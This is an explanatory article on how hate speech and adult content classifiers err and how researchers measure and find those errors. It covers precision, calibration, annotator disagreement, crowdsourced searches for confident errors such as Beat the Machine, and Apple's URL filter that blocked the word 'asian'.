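# Hate speech and adult content classifiers: how they fail and how the failures are found

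## How hate speech and adult content classifiers work and how their errors are counted

Hate speech and adult content classifiers are programs that sort texts, web pages or web addresses into categories such as "hateful", "sexually explicit" or "acceptable". Social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules, and newspapers use them to screen comments from readers. Advertisers use them to keep their ads off pornographic pages, schools and internet providers use them to block websites, and language model developers use them to filter the text their models learn from. Most of these programs learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. They give each new item a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item counts as hateful or adult.

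A classifier can flag acceptable material (a false positive) or let through material that the rules forbid (a false negative). *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors over-moderation and under-moderation, and points out that both do more harm when they fall mainly on particular social groups.

### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list. The program refuses any text that contains a listed word. This takes little computing power, and anyone can see why the program refused a text, but it cannot distinguish a slur from a newspaper's report of the slur, and it misses misspellings. A block list does the same for web addresses. Someone has usually looked at each site before adding it, so the entries are mostly right, but the list misses sites that are too new to have been added.

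Address classifiers estimate whether a page is likely to be pornographic from the characters in its web address, without loading the page. Text classifiers analyse the text of the comment or page itself. A modern text classifier is usually a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and is then trained further on labelled examples of abuse. The best known is Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It closes at the end of 2026.

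The newest kind of filter is a language model that receives a written policy with each item and outputs whether the item breaks the policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are openly available examples. To change a rule, an operator rewrites a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of new labels. The drawback, according to Hartmann and colleagues, is that whoever writes the prompt now defines hate speech, and that operators track prompt versions no more carefully than model versions.

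### What the categories mean

For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to sort tweets into three classes. A tweet is hateful if it promotes violence against a person or group, or attacks, abuses or threatens them, because of a characteristic such as race or gender. It is offensive if it contains insults, threats or swearing without being hateful. Everything else is neutral. So "Venezuelans are useless" is hateful although it contains no swear word, while "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is only offensive. Implicit hate speech is less direct, relying on stereotype, irony or code. In counter-speech, people respond to hate and often repeat the words they object to.

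Toxicity is a broader idea. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone will probably leave the conversation. The service has separate scores for "identity attack", which comes closest to hate speech, and for "sexually explicit" text. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that some used the general toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the mismatch.

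Adult content is defined by its sexual subject matter, whether or not it is hostile. The hard cases are medical advice, art, sex education, and advertisements for sexual services that contain no explicit words.

### One comment and one address

Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents a plugin that a newspaper could use to screen reader comments. When a reader submits a comment, the plugin sends the text to Perspective and waits up to 300 milliseconds by default for a toxicity score. If no score arrives in time, it skips the analysis. If the score is above a threshold, which is 0.8 unless the newspaper changes it, the plugin rejects the comment. In an experiment from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Perspective gave the comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83. On default settings the plugin would reject it, although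 every rater in the study found it not at all toxic.

Web addresses are classified in a similar way. Suppose a pupil on a school network requests a hospital's page on breast screening. The filter first checks its block list and does not find the address. An address classifier then splits the address into pieces and adds up a weight for each, without reading the page's text. It learned these weights from the addresses of known adult and ordinary sites. To use invented numbers, the sum starts at −1.0, "breast" adds 3.1 and "screening" subtracts 0.6, which gives 1.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), converts this to a score of 0.82. If the school has set its threshold at 0.7, the filter blocks the page.

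Large platforms separate the score from the action more thoroughly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. The same score can therefore lead to different outcomes in different months, even if the classifier stays the same.

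### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually violating. It depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are violating, and most misreadings of classifier statistics begin with this dependence.

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and give it 10,000 comments.

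| | Half are hateful | 1% are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 5,000 | 100 |
| Hateful comments flagged (90%) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Acceptable comments flagged (5%) | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 4,500 of 4,750, about 95% | 90 of 585, about 15% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but in the second, more than five in six of the comments it flags are acceptable, because there are so many more acceptable comments for it to misclassify. For recall r, false positive rate f and prevalence p, precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). To get back to 95% precision in the second column, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one acceptable comment in 2,000. The second column's 1% prevalence is realistic, since Tonneau and colleagues measured an average of 0.7% on Twitter.

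Claims of improvement are hard to interpret without such base figures. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own early tests, new systems caught over twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Without the number of items and the share that broke the rules, an outsider cannot calculate precision or recall.

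Precision and recall are measured at one threshold, while average precision summarizes all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. To compute it, one ranks the items from highest to lowest score, notes the precision at each truly violating item and averages those values. If two of five comments are hateful and the classifier ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores about the prevalence, so an average precision of 10% is far worse than random on a balanced test set but about ten times the random score where 1% of items are hateful.

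A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual share of violating comments, so that about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are violating. A classifier can rank well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every score leaves the order of the items, and so the average precision, unchanged. Calibration also depends on prevalence. Hartmann and colleagues note from Perspective's technical documentation that Jigsaw normalised its scores to a data set that was half toxic and half not. If the scores are perfectly calibrated on such a set, a score of 0.8 means the odds that a comment is toxic are 4 to 1. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If toxic and acceptable comments otherwise look the same as before, the odds for a comment scored at 0.8 fall to 4 to 99, or about a 4% chance, and a comment scored at 0.99 has an even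 chance of being toxic.

People also rated fewer comments as toxic than the scores implied. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* compared Perspective's scores with participants' judgments, one band of scores at a time. Higher bands contained more toxic comments, but benign comments outnumbered toxic ones in almost every band, and the numbers were roughly equal only in the top band.

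### Confident errors

An operator with a limited number of moderators will usually have them review the doubtful items, such as those with scores between 0.4 and 0.8. This is a sensible way to find uncertain errors, where the score indicated doubt, but it misses confident errors, which researchers also call unknown unknowns. These are wrong decisions with scores so high or so low that nothing marks them for review.

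Platforms have built this gap into their workflow. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Facebook announced automatic removal of content with an "extremely high likelihood of violation". Meta has also explained that when its technology can analyse a piece of content, the decision to act or not is automatic. The friendly comment scored 0.83, which is on the automatic side of the newspaper's threshold. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Moderators who review only the uncertain scores in the middle would see neither the friendly comment nor the Hindi word.

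A classifier can be confident and wrong because its decision and its confidence come from the same training examples. If those examples contained almost no abuse in Hindi, the classifier misjudges abusive Hindi words, and its score does not show that the words were unfamiliar. Good calibration does not help much, since it is a property of averages. Of the items that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.95, one in twenty is acceptable, and those acceptable items may be mostly posts by one community.

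Random checks would eventually find confident errors, but slowly. In the example with 1% prevalence, the classifier missed 10 hateful comments among the 9,415 it did not flag, so a moderator would have to read over 900 comments on average to find one. The first experiments on the problem, called Beat the Machine, therefore paid people to look for such errors.

### How the data can shift

Error rates measured on a test set hold only for data like the test data. The data a classifier handles in use can differ in its inputs, in the prevalence of hate speech or adult content, or in what the labels mean. Each of these kinds of distribution shift needs a different fix.

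A classifier's inputs shift when the texts it receives differ from those it was trained on. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al.) notes that in one widely used set of hateful tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such a set by learning one person's habits, then do poorly on tweets by other people. Fixing this requires new and more varied examples.

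Prevalence shifts when the share of violating items changes but violating and non-violating items each look the same as before. This happens, for example, when a classifier moves from a test set that is half toxic to a comment section where 1% of comments are toxic. If someone has measured the new prevalence, the operator can keep the classifier and recompute the scores using the odds calculation above.

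A label's meaning changes when the same post belongs in a different category than before. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) recounts that Meta relaxed some of its content rules in January 2025. Posts that annotators had correctly labelled as violations became acceptable, and a classifier trained on those labels now misclassified them. Correcting this requires relabelling the old examples. Mark Zuckerberg announced at the same time that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence" before taking content down. A higher threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, but it doesn't change the data or the definition of a violation.

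### When people disagree about the label

All these counts depend on a right answer, which in practice is usually a majority vote among a few annotators. The votes are often close. Coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa measure agreement among annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects earlier results: an alpha of 0.5 for toxicity in Wikipedia discussions, an alpha of 0.38 for hate speech among researchers who already knew the definition, and a kappa of 0.25 for tweets on a four-point toxicity scale.

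A high percentage of agreement can hide how much coders disagree about hate speech. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a collection of about 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. The coders agreed mostly about tweets that nobody would consider removing. A majority of them saw hate speech in only 5% of the tweets, and all of them did in only 1.3%.

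Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness. *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set on the reasoning behind toxic comments, separates annotators' mistakes from cases where different answers are both correct, cases that follow from an earlier disagreement, and cases that fit none of these. But some of the disagreement depends on who is reading. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) includes a comment that calls homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour. Perspective scored it at 0.74. Every rater in the LGBTQ group called it toxic, and no rater in the control group did. At a threshold of 0.7, flagging the comment is therefore correct by the LGBTQ group's labels and a false positive by the control group's.

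Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose deciding what counts as an error by asking whether an objectively right answer exists, and whether a mistake on an obvious item is worse than one on a borderline item. If no right answer exists, or if obvious mistakes are worse, they advise scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores, rather than scoring it against the majority vote. A classifier that flags a comment which 60% of raters find hateful then earns 0.6 of a point instead of a full point. That seems right for most moderation, since even a company that believes its rules give a right answer would rather miss that comment than one that 90% of raters find hateful.

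Gordon and colleagues did a similar recalculation, with an added step to remove noise. They wanted each annotator's primary label, the one the person would give most often if asked repeatedly. They used 100,696 repeat answers in Jigsaw's toxicity data, a set of 1.8 million comments with 4 to 10 annotators each. If people depart from their primary label with probability q, two answers from the same person will differ with probability 2q(1 − q). On comments where 55% to 60% of votes went one way, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a q of 0.176. For a comment with six toxic votes and four non-toxic ones, the method attributes 54% of the labels to a primary label of toxic, 28% to a primary label of non-toxic and 18% to noise. Gordon and colleagues then drew new test labels from the primary labels and scored two classifiers against them: a real model with a popular design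 from Jigsaw's public competition, and an imaginary "oracle" that always predicts the majority vote correctly.

| Measure (published May 2021) | Real model, majority labels | Real model, adjusted | Oracle, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random acceptable one, so a coin toss earns 0.5. Recall collapses because anyone who finds a comment toxic when most people do not now counts as someone the classifier failed. On a set of web pages rated for adult content, the oracle reached 79.5% accuracy, against 91.1% on photographs of everyday objects. Removing noise had raised the adult figure only slightly, from 79.1%, so people really do disagree about what is adult.

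The exact numbers are uncertain. A second way of estimating the noise raises the oracle's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. In a check on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, the adjustment brought accuracy only 27.4% closer to the value from those people's usual answers. Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's results the best any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but overstated for the other measures in the table. Any classifier can raise its recall by flagging more comments, and a program that ranked comments by the share of people who object would beat a yes-or-no oracle on ROC AUC. Still, the limit comes from the people who labelled the comments, not the 2021 model, so a better model would face much the same limit on the same labels.

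Training moderators to apply a rulebook rather than their own opinions seems to narrow their disagreements without ending them. Tonneau and colleagues gave their annotators extensive guidelines and had them practise until alpha reached 0.7. But in a study that Gordon and colleagues cite, expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum reached a kappa of only 0.46 and disagreed about 29% of removed posts.

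Researchers have since built annotator disagreement into both training and testing. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares a model that learns from majority votes with one that learns from the split, so that two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" become 0.67 and 0.33. For testing, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses three to six votes per item to estimate the probability that each of 1,200 items is hateful. If a classifier flags an item with a 0.7 probability of being hateful, that adds 0.7 to the true positives and 0.3 to the false positives. Such measures need several labels per item and, as *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) warns, become unstable when there are few labels.

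Resnick and colleagues offer a more tangible measure called rater equivalence, the number of people who would have to pool their judgments to match the classifier. They applied it to an early Jigsaw classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia, using comments with 10 to 20 raters each. They estimated that the classifier matched 4.24 raters before calibration and 7.63 after, with wide margins of error, although calibration barely changed how well it ranked the comments. The classifier's original developers had estimated that it matched between three and five raters, scoring it against the majority of ten raters on a sample with extra comments from blocked users.

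## Beat the Machine: paying people to find confident errors

Advertisers do not want their brands to appear next to racist or pornographic material, so companies such as AdSafe Media built classifiers to check web pages before an ad ran on them. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost used data and advice from AdSafe and paid members of the public to find errors made by two such classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The payment was highest for pages where the classifier was both wrong and very confident. A longer journal version followed in 2015.

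Beat the Machine grew out of an earlier method's failures. In the talk *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (2011), Ipeirotis explained that advertisers often needed a new classifier within days. A drug company, for example, had to keep its ads off pages about swine flu. The team therefore asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to search the web for examples of a given type of page. This quickly produced enough pages to train a classifier, but the workers had no reason to look for anything new, and after a while they sent only pages like the ones already collected. The classifier did very well in tests because the test pages came from the same collection, but it then confidently misclassified kinds of page that nobody had submitted.

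### Why the errors stay hidden

When an ad classifier passes a hateful page as acceptable, the ad runs and the company usually never finds out. Some other classifiers' errors come to light without any effort. For example, if a bank's fraud detector misses a stolen card, the cardholder complains.

Random checks are even slower here than in the earlier example, where 1% of comments were hateful. Attenberg and colleagues put hate speech at under 0.1% of web pages. Suppose the share is exactly 0.1%, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of acceptable ones. (The paper misprints this as a "95% error rate".) Among 20,000 random pages, 20 are hateful and the classifier misses one, so a reviewer would have to check 20,000 pages, on average, to find one missed hateful page. Skipping the flagged pages would hardly help, because the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the 19,980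 acceptable pages, or about 1,000, and about 19,000 pages would remain.

Ipeirotis reported that Mechanical Turk workers rated 2,500 websites an hour for adult content at $12 an hour, while student interns rated 200 an hour at $15. At those rates, the Mechanical Turk workers would check 20,000 pages in eight hours for $96, with only one opinion per page, and the interns would check them for $1,500. Either way, the company finds only one error, which is not enough to reveal a pattern. Yet a classifier with these error rates would let through 50,000 hateful pages for every billion it checked.

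Reviewing only the content that the classifier is unsure about would be cheaper, but it misses confident errors and is unlikely to find kinds of hate that the developers never considered. Attenberg and colleagues give the examples of hatred of dwarves and hatred of data miners, both of which they say are real.

### How the task changed

In the original design, workers submitted URLs of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five URLs and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misjudged. The researchers identified these errors by comparing the classifier's output with the judgment of trusted reviewers recruited separately. This took from a few minutes to a few hours. In the meantime, workers could not tell whether they were doing well, so they had little feedback to learn from.

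The researchers then showed workers the classifier's output as soon as they entered an address, and asked whether it was correct. A worker who thought it was wrong could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once a reviewer agreed. This solved the waiting problem, but a worse one emerged because workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had labelled as hate speech, which were much easier to find. In the example above, they outnumber missed hateful pages by about 1,000 to 1. Other workers cheated by entering random addresses and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

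To get the errors they wanted, the researchers split the work into two tasks. In one, workers looked for offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless, and in the other, for harmless pages that it had labelled offensive. Workers found this easier to understand, and the system could now reject useless submissions automatically. If a worker on the first task entered a page that the classifier clearly rated as hateful, the system could reject it because the classifier had not missed it. Under the old rules, a worker could claim that such a page was harmless and hope that the reviewer would agree.

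A flat bonus still paid as much for a near miss as for a serious failure, so in the final design the bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 1,000 points, worth 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. Workers also earned a small bonus for some pages that the classifier got right with low confidence, such as a hateful page given only a 60% chance of being hateful, because these pages revealed a weak spot.

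Even this did not stop workers from returning to the same gap once they had found it, as Ipeirotis illustrates with pornography in several languages. His talk outlines a further change, in which workers would earn the most for confident errors the researchers could not have predicted, less for confident errors in an area already known to be weak, and the least wherever the classifier was uncertain. This scheme requires predicting where the classifier will fail, so it depends on the errors having a pattern.

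### What the workers found

The researchers compared the workers' submissions with stratified sampling, a common way to check a classifier. This method divides the range of scores into equal bands and draws the same number of pages from each. With ten bands and a sample of 1,000 pages, a reviewer checks 100 pages from each band, even if nearly all pages on the web fall into the lowest one. This finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes many more pages with uncertain scores. Student interns checked the pages.

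| Classifier | Errors among pages from stratified sampling | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors that the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors from stratified sampling were near misses. About four in every 15 submissions exposed an error of some kind, so about one in 15 exposed an error at full confidence. The four errors would have cost the researchers at most $2 in bonuses. That is far below the $96 for one missed page in the earlier example, but the $2 leaves out the reviewers' pay and any small bonuses for uncertain answers, and the example's 95% accuracy is only an illustration.

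The difference in severity is better evidence for the method than the difference in error rates. As Attenberg and colleagues point out, drawing more pages from the doubtful bands would raise the error rate of stratified sampling, but the additional errors would all be near misses. The workers' 27% is also a share of the pages they submitted, not of all the pages they tried. They saw the classifier's output before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could discard pages it got right, and the error rate across all the pages they tried may have been much lower. Confident errors found per hour of work would have been a fairer measure.

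The two groups differed in more than their rewards. The workers could search the entire web and got immediate feedback, while the students judged pages that someone else had sampled. The experiment shows that the combination of rewards, feedback and open search finds more serious errors than stratified sampling does, but not how much each part contributes. A comparison with workers on a flat bonus would have helped, since the rising bonus was the last part the researchers redesigned.

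The results also don't measure how common these errors are on the web. In his talk, Ipeirotis put the error rate among submissions at 10 to 100 times the classifier's base rate. The factors in the table are much lower, about 1.6 and 3, presumably because stratified sampling already favours pages with a high chance of error. But any such ratio depends on how hard people look. A worker might find twenty pages of a kind that hardly anyone visits, or just one of a kind that carries thousands of ads. Ipeirotis planned to measure how common each newly discovered kind of error was and to pay more for the common ones.

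It is also unclear how close the classifiers were to AdSafe's real product. Attenberg and colleagues describe a live deployment of their system, but they write in their acknowledgements that the models are "not necessarily" ones any company used in production. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many bad pages got past AdSafe, but much stronger evidence that untrained people can find serious gaps in a classifier that scores well on standard tests.

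Finally, the researchers assumed that nobody would dispute the right answer once it was known. This is doubtful for adult content. Ipeirotis himself described in a talk how AdSafe's chief executive rated 80% of general-audience sites as needing parental guidance, and every parental-guidance site as restricted. If restricted sites count as adult, a reviewer with his standards would confirm as misses many pages that other reviewers would call harmless. This matters less for extreme cases, since he and the other raters agreed about pornography.

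### Testing whether the errors form patterns

A list of confident errors is most useful if the errors have something in common. If they are unrelated, a company can do little except add each page to a block list. To test whether they were related, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier to separate the offensive pages that the original had missed from the harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. They used only errors that the workers had found, training the classifier on some and testing it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. If the errors were unrelated, training on some of them would not help the classifier with the others.

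The new classifier did well, so the errors had something in common. A classifier trained in the same way on the students' pages did less well, which makes sense if those pages were mostly borderline cases. The classifier trained on the workers' pages did poorly on the students' pages, and vice versa. The two methods had found different kinds of error, so one cannot replace the other.

Part of the pattern may come from the workers, however. Suppose one of them discovers that the classifier misses pornography in a particular language and submits thirty such pages. A new classifier that learns from twenty of them will easily recognize the other ten. Ipeirotis remarked that people kept probing the gaps they had found, so this is a serious possibility. One could test it by putting each worker's pages entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If the pattern then became weaker,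 the broader claim that confident errors usually cluster would be in doubt, but the gaps would still be real, and an advertiser would want to know about them.

Finding a pattern was also easier than fixing it. Ipeirotis reported that the team could not add the errors to the existing classifier without making it perform worse overall. Attenberg and colleagues had recognized that a large batch of extreme errors could distort a classifier, much as a few extreme points can tilt a line fitted through data. But a technique called boosting improves classifiers by giving more weight to the cases they get wrong, so the problem may lie in how the errors are added.

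One alternative is to leave the original classifier unchanged and build a second one to find its mistakes. *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) describes a 2020 method of this type, called patterned Beat the Machine. People first describe what the known errors have in common, and a second classifier trained on those patterns searches for more. A company could run it alongside the original classifier and send every match to a reviewer, whatever score the original gave it.

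### From searching the web to contradicting rules

Ipeirotis later applied the approach to finance. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he described asking independent analysts to think up forms of financial misconduct absent from the records of past cases. He argued that a classifier works as if its data were complete, while people can imagine what is missing.

Other researchers tried to make the search cheaper by automating it. Han and colleagues describe algorithms that divide a fixed set of test items into groups, then spend most of the labelling budget on groups that have already yielded confident errors. These algorithms don't need people to search the web, but they can only find errors that are already in the test set. This is a severe limit for hate speech because, at a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 random web pages contain about ten hateful ones, and probably none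 of an unusual kind.

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combined the two approaches by giving people a hint about where to look. The method first extracts simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident decisions. For film reviews, one rule might be that a review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad". A worker then receives a review that fits the rule and that the classifier confidently labelled positive. If the review is really negative, the worker has found a confident error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule, for example as "The best part of this film was the end". An algorithm chooses the next rule, favouring those that have produced errors while still trying the others.

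They scored the method by the number of confident errors found minus the cost of the workers' actions. It beat an earlier algorithm by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text-message spam. The rules accounted for much of the gain on food reviews and spam but made little difference on film reviews, probably because they described the classifier poorly there. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the algorithm.

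Vandenhof and Law did not compare their method with Beat the Machine, so these results don't show that it works better. They also created the blind spots by removing a cluster of similar texts from the training data, to ensure there were enough errors to find. Such a gap may be easier to locate than one that nobody planned. Their simple classifier weighed individual words, so short rules about words could describe it fairly well. Such rules would probably miss more of what a modern neural network does, because it takes account of word order and context.

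Han and colleagues instead looked for cases where people and the classifier differ on which items are similar. They worked with photographs, which are much harder to invent than text. In one of their examples, a classifier that had never seen aeroplanes labelled one as a bird with 99.9% confidence. The classifier treated the photograph as similar to pictures of birds, but people described it much as they described other aeroplanes. The method flags confident decisions where the two kinds of similarity differ most, adds the correct labels and retrains the classifier. The classifier then makes some of its remaining errors with low confidence, so an ordinary review of doubtful items can catch them. They too had created the gap in the training data on purpose, by leaving out three of the six types of object.

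### Language models that write the missing examples

A language model can now do much of the work that Beat the Machine paid people to do. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 with 168 paid participants. Both had to explain why a classifier had made a confident error, suggest another weakness it might have, and write new labelled examples of both weaknesses. The researchers added these examples to the training data, increasing it by about 2%, and retrained the classifier.

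They did this with two classifiers, the small model BERT and the larger Llama 2, on three tasks: telling positive film reviews from negative ones, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. On average, GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 22.37%, and people's examples reduced them by 15.78%. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its original level. Paying people cost $1,072, and using GPT-3.5 cost $46.

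The gap in quality is less certain than the gap in price. The published averages are close to what pooling all the errors would give, which puts the most weight on the tasks with the most errors. Each task has four set-ups, which combine two classifiers with two ways of altering the test texts. If every set-up counts equally, the published error counts give the following reductions. The relabelling column shows the results when the researchers only corrected the labels of known errors and trained the classifier on them.

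| Task | Relabelling known errors | Examples from GPT-3.5 | Examples from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 6% | 28% | 44% |
| Is a film review positive? | 8% | 24% | 19% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 10% | 19% | 3% |
| All twelve set-ups | 8% | 23% | 22% |

On this count, people and GPT-3.5 were almost level overall, but people were much less consistent. They did best at comparing sentences, and in one case noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. On the question task, several participants misunderstood what to do, and in one set-up the participants' examples increased confident errors by about 5%. Clearer instructions might have removed much of GPT-3.5's advantage. Both kinds of new example did better overall than relabelling, which suggests it is worth looking beyond the errors already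 found.

The implications for hate speech and adult content are less clear, because Lippmann and colleagues tested neither. They also counted an error as confident if the classifier's confidence was at least 65%. A classifier choosing between two answers always has at least 50% confidence in its choice, so their total includes errors that Attenberg and colleagues would have rewarded only modestly. They counted errors on texts that a program had altered to cause mistakes, by swapping words or changing letters, and fewer errors on such texts do not necessarily mean fewer errors on a new form of abuse. A language model may be least useful for new forms of abuse, because its training data, like the classifier's, may not include a recent coded insult.

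Later work has not yet settled the question. *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling* (Lippmann, 2026), a dissertation that includes the experiment, lists the same three tasks and two classifiers. It also contains a hate speech study, but that study measures how much people value correct, wrong and withheld decisions, to determine when a human should take over from the classifier.

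## Adult-website filters that judge a page by its address

iPhone owners, rather than paid testers, found an error in Apple's adult-website filter. In early 2021, iPhones with the "Limit Adult Websites" parental control switched on would not open any page with the word "asian" in its address. Google puts search terms in the address of its results page, so the filter also blocked searches for "Asian food" and "Asian countries".

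Steven Shen, an app developer, had reported the problem to Apple in December 2019 and received no reply. It became widely known in February 2021 through his Twitter post and The Independent's *Apple's 'adult' filters stop iPhone users Googling the word 'Asian'*. In April 2021, about 16 months after Shen's report, Mashable found that a test version of the next iPhone software no longer blocked such searches, according to an update to the blog post *iPhone's Adult Content Filter Blocks Anything "Asian"* (2021).

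### Working out the rule by trying words

Apple did not answer reporters' questions, so journalists and users typed in words to see what the filter blocked. The Independent found that it also blocked "teen", "amateur" and "mature". VICE's *Apple's Adult Content Filter Blocks Anything 'Asian.' And 'Daddy'?* added "ebony", "daddy", "massage" and several others, and noted that these are among the most popular searches on Pornhub. But The Independent reported that the filter allowed "black", "Korean", "French" and "schoolgirl", which are also popular on pornographic sites, so popularity does not fully explain which words were blocked.

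An employee may have typed a list of forbidden words, or a classifier may have learned them from examples. Shen suspected the second, as did Li Xiaofan, a professor of information systems whom VICE interviewed. A simple classifier of this kind divides a word's frequency in adult addresses by its frequency in ordinary ones, and uses the logarithm of that ratio as the word's weight. As an invented example, suppose "asian" appears in 2% of the adult addresses in the training data and 0.05% of the ordinary ones. The ratio is 40, so the weight is ln 40, or 3.7. If "black" also appears in 2% of adult addresses, but in 1% of ordinary ones because of Black Friday and blackberries, its weight is only ln 2, or 0.7. The classifier could then block one word and allow the other even though nobody had chosen either. If the ordinary examples included more Asian restaurants, newspapers and charities, the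 weight of "asian" would fall.

The tests fit this explanation, but most of them also fit a carelessly typed list. The best evidence against a list comes from Engadget, whose reporter could search for "Asian restaurants" but not for "Asian cuisine". In a classifier that adds up weights, "restaurants" could offset part of the weight of "asian", whereas a list would block both phrases. However, the blog post quotes a test by Gizmodo in which the filter did block "Asian restaurants near me". The address of a results page also contains codes for details such as the browser, so two people who search for the same words may test different addresses.

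The filter may not have looked only at addresses. The blogger could not open various Wikipedia pages, and a reader could not open the blog's own comments page, but pages with "asian" in the address almost always have it in the text as well. A tester could check which one triggers the filter by adding the word to the address of an unrelated page, then trying a page that has the word only in its text. Apple may also have used more than one filter, since The Independent found that a Mac with the same setting still showed search results for "Asian".

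The right repair depends on why the filter blocked "Asian". If Apple used a hand-typed list of blocked words, deleting the word would fix the error completely. If it used a classifier that had seen too few ordinary sites about Asia, an exception for "Asian" would fix only that word, and the classifier could still block other harmless words for the same reason. Mashable's finding that "Asian" now worked fits either explanation. Retesting "teen" and "mature" on the same software would have given more evidence about which was correct.

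The filter also let a lot of pornography through. VICE could open Reddit's adult sections, OnlyFans and a pornographic site popular in East Asia, whose addresses reveal little about their content. Users had complained about the filter since 2014, and an earlier version had blocked searches for "safe sex" and "sex education".

### Words inside other words

Domain names contain no spaces, so their words run together. A filter that matches only whole words misses adult sites whose names join several words, but one that matches a word's letters anywhere in a name also blocks harmless names that happen to contain that sequence. Programmers call this wrongful blocking the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word.

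*Efficient filtering of adult content using textual information* (Largillier, Peyronnet and Peyronnet, 2015) describes a page filter, built for a search engine, that takes the second approach. The filter looks for 27 terms anywhere in the address, even inside longer words, so it would count "sex" in the addresses of councils in Essex and Sussex. This does less damage than it would in a pure word filter, because the result is only one of the program's 23 features.

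Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, dealt with the problem by sorting words by how ambiguous they are. Their program searches for a few unmistakable terms anywhere in the address, even inside other words. They kept short sequences such as "ass" off this list because "ass" would have removed pages about Massachusetts. Other explicit terms must appear as whole words. Words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" count only if the address contains at least two of them.

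Under these rules, the filter keeps a page on sex education, because its address has only one ambiguous word. But it would remove a news story with "escort" and "sex trafficking" in its address, because that makes two. Requiring three ambiguous words would keep the story but also let more pornography through.

### When the list is wrong

Block lists avoid these problems but have others. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) attributes false positives (overblocking) and false negatives (underblocking) to imperfect patterns and to incomplete or outdated lists. Even an accurate list can be unsuited to the filter's purpose.

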